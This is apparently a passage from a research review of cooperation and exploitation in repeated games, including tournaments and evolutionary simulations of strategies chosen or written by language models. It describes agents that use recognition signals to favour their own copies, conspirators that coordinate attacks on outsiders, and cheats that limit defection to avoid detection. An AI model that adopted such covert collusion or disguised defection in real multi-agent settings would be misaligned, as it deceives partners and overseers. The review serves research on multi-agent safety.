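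The signal has to include a defection, since any friendly program might open with cooperation alone. When two copies of the first machine meet, the signal loses them only 2 points each, so they score 598 instead of 600 in a 200-round match. A lone tit-for-tat player entering a population of these machines fails the test in round 3. The machines then defect against it, and it gets only about 200 points a match.

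This makes them hard to displace. In populations of fourteen, copies of the first machine eliminated a single newcomer 99.7% of the time, compared with 92.9% if selection favoured neither side. The machine was much weaker as an invader, ranking 46th of 164 strategies, because a lone copy has no other copies to recognise. The best invaders were programs trained to score points, which never defected first. The top one took over the population 21% of the time, compared with 7.1% by chance. Programs trained that way don't appear to have developed recognition signals. A developer who selects agents for surviving in a population could therefore unintentionally produce agents that favour their own kind.

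### Cheats that cooperate with each other

*The conditional defector strategies can violate the most crucial supporting mechanisms* (Ibrahim, 2022) uses the term *conditional defector* for a cheat that cooperates in some respects, or gives up part of its profit, to survive. The Southampton team's ordinary members fit this description.

Ibrahim simulated agents harvesting resources from separate patches. Cooperators took half of what they found and cheats took 99%. When each agent bore the full burden of moving between patches, the cheats exhausted their own patches and died out in nearly all of the 15 runs. When nearby agents of the same type shared that burden, the cheats wiped out the cooperators in all 48 runs, even though the cheats started as only 10% of the population and the cooperators could share the burden too.

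In a second simulation, cheats harvested less to be harder to detect, and they took over despite punishment. This is weaker evidence, because Ibrahim chose pairs of harvest levels and detection rates at which the cheats would win. It shows that giving up some harvest to avoid detection can work, but not how often it would. In the prisoner's dilemma, a disguise that made every partner cooperate would be worth up to 2 points a round.

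Conditional defectors are more dangerous when they attack together. Kretchmer and Crandall studied this in *Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Threats in Mixed-Motive Societies*, using the Junior High Game, in which ten players start with a popularity of 100 and use tokens each round to protect themselves, help others or attack. Two of the players were conspirators, who identified themselves to each other by keeping all their tokens in the first round and then attacked the weakest outsider together. Such a pair can dominate the other eight players if those players don't coordinate.

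Agents from earlier work had learned to survive by keeping about 90% of their tokens. This eliminated the conspirators but left the agents with an average popularity of only 72. Kretchmer and Crandall tried adding a fear response, letting agents send each other messages, and training each agent alongside copies of itself.

| Agents (without the fear response) | Final popularity with conspirators | Final popularity without them |
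|---|---|---|
| Trained with random others | 81 | 123 |
| Same, with messages | 85 | 119 |
| Trained with copies | 149 | 283 |
| Same, with messages | 181 | 265 |

Training with copies helped most. These agents counterattacked together and then went back to helping one another, and they still eliminated at least 93% of the conspirators. Messages helped against the conspirators, but fear alone made no significant difference. The conspirators followed the same script in training and testing, so a coalition with other tactics might do better. The agents also failed in some games against players modelled on human behaviour, a threat they hadn't trained for. In those games, a few of these players became powerful and then destroyed everyone else.

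### Matching the defence to the attack

| Attack | Suitable defence | Identity needed | Shared records needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect and find another partner | Make changing partners slow | None | None |
| Cheat many strangers under one name | Refuse partners who defected on cooperators | A lasting name | Both sides' moves |
| Cheat and return under a new name | A fee or dues for each name | A name that is costly to replace | Yes, or nobody needs a new name |
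| Enter many agents that support one leader | Limit entries per owner | A name tied to an owner | None |
| Attack outsiders as a coalition | Retaliate together | Names that last for the match | Warnings about attackers |
| Cheat in a single meeting | A mediator or contract | None beyond the meeting | None |

Mediators and contracts depend least on identifying agents because they act before a cheat can leave. Both need an enforcer that each side trusts, and contracts also need money that the enforcer can seize. Where these requirements are met, mediators and contracts look like the best choice for agents that rarely meet twice.

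Shared records need more than lasting names to be reliable, because a group of agents can build up good records by cooperating with one another. Suppose a cheat can choose its partners in the version of Heller and Mohlin's example where a sixth of agents defect after seeing one defection. It cooperates with accomplices in 80% of its rounds and defects on outsiders in the other 20%. An outsider who sees two of its past moves finds no defection 64% of the time and two defections only 4% of the time, so outsiders cooperate with it in about 91% of meetings. The cheat averages 3.3 points a round, more than an honest agent gets. If agents can freely create new names, the cheat can even create its own accomplices, though cooperating with its own copies brings it no real gain. A record-keeper could ignore rounds between agents with the same owner, but only if it knows who owns them.

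## Populations of language-model agents

In CoopEval, simulated users switched to whichever models scored best, which put the models under a simple form of natural selection. Other researchers have also put language models under selection in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but without mediators, contracts or shared records. In some of their experiments the model chooses every move, and in others it writes a complete strategy that runs as code.

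### Models that choose each move

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven evolutionary tournaments in which language models made nearly 32,000 decisions. Six of the tournaments began with 24 agents: two copies each of ten established strategies, an OpenAI model and a Google model. In each of five phases, all the agents played one another with the payoffs used here, and strategies with above-average scores then gained copies, which replaced copies of the rest. The models' prompt included the probability that the match would end after each round and an instruction to maximise their total score.

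The table shows how many copies each strategy had in the last phase of four tournaments. The older models are GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the newer ones are GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Chance of ending after each round | 10% (older models) | 10% (newer) | 25% (newer) | 75% (newer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
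| Grim trigger | 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Suspicious tit-for-tat (defects first) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Bayesian player | 3 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| OpenAI model | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Google model | 2 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| Four other strategies | 2 | 3 | 8 | 0 |

Tit-for-tat survived when the chance of another round (δ) was 0.9 or 0.75, high enough in theory for it to deter defection. When δ was only 0.25, a permanent defector could expect 5.33 points from a match with tit-for-tat, while a cooperator could expect 4. Even grim trigger could reduce a defector's expected later score by only 0.67 points, less than the 2 points gained by defecting. Suspicious tit-for-tat survived because it opens with defection and then copies its opponent, and Gemini did not cooperate with it, so nearly every player was defecting by the end.

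In that tournament, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 2% of its moves and GPT-4o mini in 96%. In a sample of the models' written explanations, Gemini's nearly always mentioned how soon the match might end. In one case, Gemini miscalculated the expected length as four rounds instead of 1.33, and cooperated.

Survival in the longer matches is weak evidence of success because the tournaments rounded each strategy's number of copies. After each phase, they multiplied that number by the square of the strategy's score relative to the average, then rounded the result to a whole number. A strategy with two copies keeps both if it scores between 87% and 112% of the average. Payne and Alloui-Cros call the 25% condition a "sweet spot" because nothing changed there in five phases, but rounding could produce the same stability. They also ran each condition only once, so a difference of one or two copies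 may be luck.

The Bayesian player, which did best in the long matches with newer models, is adaptive. It estimates whether its partner is playing tit-for-tat, grim trigger, always cooperate or always defect, and plays the best reply to the most likely one. The tournament included neither always cooperate nor always defect, but this probably did little harm, because the best reply to a random player or an alternator is to defect every time, just as it is against a permanent defector. The Bayesian player's growth didn't drive out tit-for-tat, because the best reply to tit-for-tat in long matches is to cooperate. In the shortest matches, the Bayesian player had almost no time to learn, and it died out along with the reciprocators.

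### The rules behind the moves

The models in these tournaments did not play tit-for-tat. In the 10% condition, after a round in which the model defected and its partner cooperated, GPT-4o mini returned to cooperation 33% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 20%, whereas tit-for-tat always would. This looks closer to grim trigger. However, the rates combine all partners, and steady defection is the best response to some of them, such as the random player.

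Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, measured the models' rules more directly. They described a single situation, asked for a move, and repeated this 50 times for the first round and for each possible outcome of the previous round. The prompt called the two options L and R and didn't mention the prisoner's dilemma. These are the resulting probabilities of cooperating, with the model's own last move first:

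| Model | First move | After C, C | After C, D | After D, C | After D, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.82 | 1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.54 | about 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.98 | 0.56 |

GPT-4o played grim trigger, and Llama played something like generous tit-for-tat. Claude's rule, Forgiver, responds to an exploitative move by defecting once and then cooperating again. A permanent defector can therefore exploit it every second round, as with win-stay, lose-shift and GPT-5's rule. Pal and colleagues found that when each round has a 1% chance of being the last, only the rules of GPT-4o and Llama are still equilibria.

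Claude's rule nevertheless came first in 12 of the 15 tournaments, each held under different conditions, among the five models' rules. In the basic condition, only Gemini's rule defected first, so the ranking depended on how well the others recovered from its defections, and Forgiver recovers quickly. The tournaments didn't include a permanent defector, which would have been a harder test.

An older model, Claude 3 Haiku, was similarly lucky in Payne and Alloui-Cros's last tournament, where the field was three language models, the Bayesian player and a random player. It cooperated 63% of the time after being exploited and 40% of the time after mutual defection. If it kept to those rates regardless of its partner's moves, a permanent defector would score about 33 points against it in an average match, compared with 30 for cooperating. Claude 3 Haiku still grew from four copies to five in the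 tournament.

Singh's 2025 study tested language models against a much wider field of about 240 established strategies, and the models did about as well as the best of them. But those strategies were not designed to exploit the habits of language models.

A model's rule also depends heavily on its instructions. Adding "Exploit the other agent as much as possible" made all five models tested by Pal and colleagues defect almost always. "Maximize your own number of points" had nearly the same effect on Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini. The newer models in the 2025 tournaments received a similar instruction but cooperated in more than 85% of their moves when matches were long. One possible reason is that they saw the match history and had to explain their reasoning before each move, while Pal and colleagues asked for only a single letter. The two studies also used different versions of these models,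 which could also explain the difference.

The models also differed in how sensitive they were to match length. Claude Sonnet 4 used Forgiver even when each round had a 50% chance of being the last. Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated less as that chance rose, much as Gemini 2.5 Flash had. In matches of exactly ten rounds, only GPT-5 defected in the last round.

### Models that write strategies

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each write 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies, which GPT-4o turned into code. They did this for each of three kinds of prompt. One asked for a strategy directly, another also had the model criticise and rewrite it, and the third presented the game as a real-world problem such as a trade negotiation.

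Each agent in the simulations had an attitude instead of a fixed strategy. For each 1,000-round match, it drew one of the 25 strategies written for that attitude. Populations of twelve agents then went through a Moran process until only one attitude was left. The researchers ran this 100 times for each condition. In conditions with errors, each move had a 10% chance of being reversed.

Zúñiga Bolívar repeated the experiment in May 2026 with four newer models and 500 runs per condition, letting each model code its own strategies. An August follow-up, *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026), tested four Chinese models and used GPT-5.4 Mini to code all the strategies. The table shows the percentage of runs that aggression won, as a range across the three prompts.

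| Model | Equal start | Equal start, errors | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Aggressive share at the start* | *33* | *33* | *67* | *67* |
| GPT-4o | 13–19 | 16–28 | 35–66 | 59–63 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4–16 | 15–37 | 36–50 | 41–61 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2–12 | 14–31 | 22–46 | 52–66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2–23 | 24–29 | 12–59 | 60–64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2–24 | 20–40 | 24–65 | 61–77 |
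| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14–27 | 31–36 | 36–62 | 63–70 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9–16 | 38–42 | 37–48 | 72–75 |
| Qwen3-Max | 1–14 | 29–44 | 19–43 | 58–77 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2–18 | 25–31 | 17–57 | 55–63 |
| GLM-5.1 | 8–23 | 35–41 | 45–70 | 66–80 |

Without errors, aggression nearly always won less often than its starting share, the rate expected if all attitudes did equally well. Most cooperative and neutral strategies cooperated with each other and retaliated against defectors, so aggressive agents earned little from anyone. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and the direct prompt, for example, aggressive agents averaged about 1.24 points a round whatever their partner's attitude, while cooperative and neutral agents earned 3 from each other. Even in a population of eight aggressive agents and four others, the cooperative agents averaged 1.72.

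Errors removed most of this advantage. When moves could go wrong and aggression started with a 67% majority, it won 65% of runs on average across the four models in the May study. Selection had therefore mostly stopped working against aggression, which usually won because it started as the larger group. The range of 52% to 77% doesn't mean that selection favoured it.

One reason is that errors damage cooperation between cooperators, as they do for tit-for-tat. Two agents who always tried to cooperate would average 2.89 points at this error rate. With the direct prompt, GPT-4o's cooperative strategies averaged 2.62 with each other and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's averaged only 2.07. Claude's average rose to 2.51 when the prompt described a real-world problem, perhaps because the story made accidents a more obvious possibility. A second reason, Willis and colleagues suggest, is that errors make mild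 aggression harder to recognize.

### How self-critique helps aggression

The self-critique prompt generally raised the payoffs of aggressive strategies relative to cooperative ones, because the revised aggressive strategies cooperated more. The effect appeared in all four models in the May study and in all four Chinese models.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the clearest case. These are the average payoffs per round without errors:

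| Pairing | Direct prompt | After self-critique |
|---|---|---|
| Two aggressive agents, each | 1.00 | 2.43 |
| Aggressive agent against cooperative | 1.89 | 2.82 |
| Cooperative agent against aggressive | 1.89 | 2.77 |
| Two cooperative agents, each | 2.98 | 3.00 |

In a population of eight aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral agents, the cooperative agents outscore the aggressive ones by 66% with the direct prompt, but by only 11% after self-critique. The smaller gap makes selection much weaker and luck more important, and aggression's share of wins rises from 12% to 59%.

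Willis and colleagues warn that this narrowing could be dangerous. But the number of aggressive wins exaggerates the harm, because the winners after self-critique are far less aggressive. If the other two attitudes earn about 3 points once they have taken over, the average payoff at the end of a run falls only from about 2.74 to 2.66. GPT-5.4 Mini is more worrying because its revised aggressive strategies still earned only 1.07 points from each other, so a population they took over would be almost as badly off as one of permanent defectors.

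A smaller gap doesn't always help aggression spread. When GPT-4o populations started with an aggressive majority, self-critique reduced how often aggression won from 66% to 49%. With the direct prompt, aggressive agents earned 1.81 against an aggressive opponent and cooperative agents earned only 1.55, so cooperators had trouble spreading. With self-critique, both earned more against aggressive opponents, but cooperators gained more, rising to 2.53 while aggressive agents rose to 2.20.

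### Differences between providers

OpenAI's models look cooperative in both kinds of experiment and Google's look more opportunistic, but the experiments measure different things. GPT-4o mini seemed cooperative because it chose to cooperate, even when that was a mistake. GPT-5.4 Mini seems cooperative in the table because its aggressive strategies were so crude that they seldom won. With the direct prompt, these strategies cooperated with each other in under 1% of rounds. Qwen3-Max's aggressive strategies never cooperated with each other, and they won just 1% of runs from an equal start. A user who asks GPT-5.4 Mini or Qwen3-Max for an aggressive strategy gets something close to permanent defection, which reciprocators handle well.

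Models from one company can also differ substantially. With the direct prompt and an equal start, aggression won 2% of error-free runs for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 14% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Chinese models ranged from 1% to 9%, and their average matched that of the May study's four models, all American. Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that the laboratory matters more than the country. The August study also describes Kimi and Qwen as resistant to aggression and DeepSeek and GLM as more vulnerable, but that grouping fits poorly once moves can go wrong. With the same prompt and start, errors raised aggression's win rate for Qwen from 1% to 44%, the highest figure in that column of the table.

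Using one model to code every strategy removes a possible source of bias, since a laboratory's model might write good strategies but poor code. To test whether the choice of coder mattered, the August study had DeepSeek V4 recode about a tenth of the strategies. Aggressive strategies' share of wins changed by at most 4 percentage points, which is only mildly reassuring because recoding every strategy might have changed it more. In five of twelve cases, the recoding also changed whether cooperative or neutral strategies won most often, so the ranking of those two is not very reliable.

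The 500 runs per condition also make the results look more precise than they are. They average out the randomness of the Moran process, but every run draws on the same 25 strategies for each attitude, and another set from the same model might have performed differently.

### Why hundreds of agents did worse

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the original team, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. It found that newer models tend to produce worse outcomes than older ones when users ask them to put individual gain first. Six models each wrote 512 "collective" and 512 "exploitative" strategies for three 20-round group games. In an evolutionary simulation with 512 users, users with low payoffs tended to copy the model and attitude of more successful users. Exploitative strategies prevailed in nearly every case. In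 the public goods game, Claude Haiku 4.5's exploitative strategies were the most common at the end of all 100 runs, whether users met in groups of 4 or of 64.

Both this study and the May one used Gemini 2.5 Flash. In two-player matches without errors, its aggressive strategies won at most 24% of runs from an equal start. In the public goods game, its groups did no better than groups with only exploitative strategies until most members had collective ones. Since the same model gave good results in one setting and poor results in the other, the age of the models can't fully explain the difference.

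The games probably account for much of the difference, because a reciprocator in a group can't punish one member without hurting the rest. In this public goods game, where the fund doubles contributions, withholding 1 point takes 0.5 points from each other member in a group of four, but only 0.03 in a group of 64.

The populations differed too. In the two-player studies, a model's aggressive strategies played only against strategies written by the same model, and the population included neutral strategies that mostly reciprocated. The group study had no neutral strategies, and its population mixed strategies from different models, which let Claude's exploiters profit from more trusting strategies written by weaker models. When users switched, a random 10% of them also received a new model or attitude, which could bring exploiters back after they had disappeared.

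The finding about newer models partly reflects how well they follow instructions. Mistral 7B, one of the older models, wrote almost the same strategies whether the prompt asked for collective or exploitative ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 did what the prompt asked, so whether its agents cooperated depended on the user's instructions. Its exploitative groups defected throughout the public goods game, but in a game about a shared natural resource, it was the only model whose all-collective groups achieved the best possible result at every group size.

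Some poor results had causes other than selfishness. In a game where half the group had to contribute to prevent a disaster, GPT-5 Mini did extremely badly in groups of 16 or more. Some of its strategies assumed a rota for contributing, although the prompt had ruled this out, and defected to punish players who didn't follow it. In the shared-resource game, collective strategies won all 100 runs with groups of four, but exploitative strategies won all 100 with groups of 64.

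### Which adversaries took part

Most of the defectors in these experiments did not target a particular rule. The Bayesian player came closest, but it considered only four types of partner, two of which weren't present. The 2025 tournaments also included a program that defected in the second round as a test. It then defected permanently against partners that retaliated and played tit-for-tat with those that didn't, so it made little use of the result.

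The aggressive strategies in the two-player studies were written without knowledge of the partners they would face. In games without errors, none of the aggressive sets averaged more than 2.82 points a round against cooperative or neutral partners, which is less than the score for mutual cooperation. Some individual strategies may have done better, but the design would have hidden this. Agents drew a new strategy for every match and passed on only their attitude, so an especially good exploiter couldn't spread through the population.

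The agents also couldn't disguise themselves with words or code, because they couldn't exchange messages, make promises, or read each other's programs. Errors let aggressive strategies pass off defections as accidents, but none of the studies asked a model to write a strategy that did this while keeping its defections just within what its partner would tolerate. The latest of these studies dates from August 2026, so the results don't cover later models, which may be better at writing such strategies.

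A more demanding test would let a model study the cooperative strategies before writing its attack. Even the simple prober described earlier, which defects once and checks the response, could gain against a set with noticeably more unconditional cooperators than grim players. Willis's team and Zúñiga Bolívar have published their strategies, so other researchers could run this test without generating new ones.
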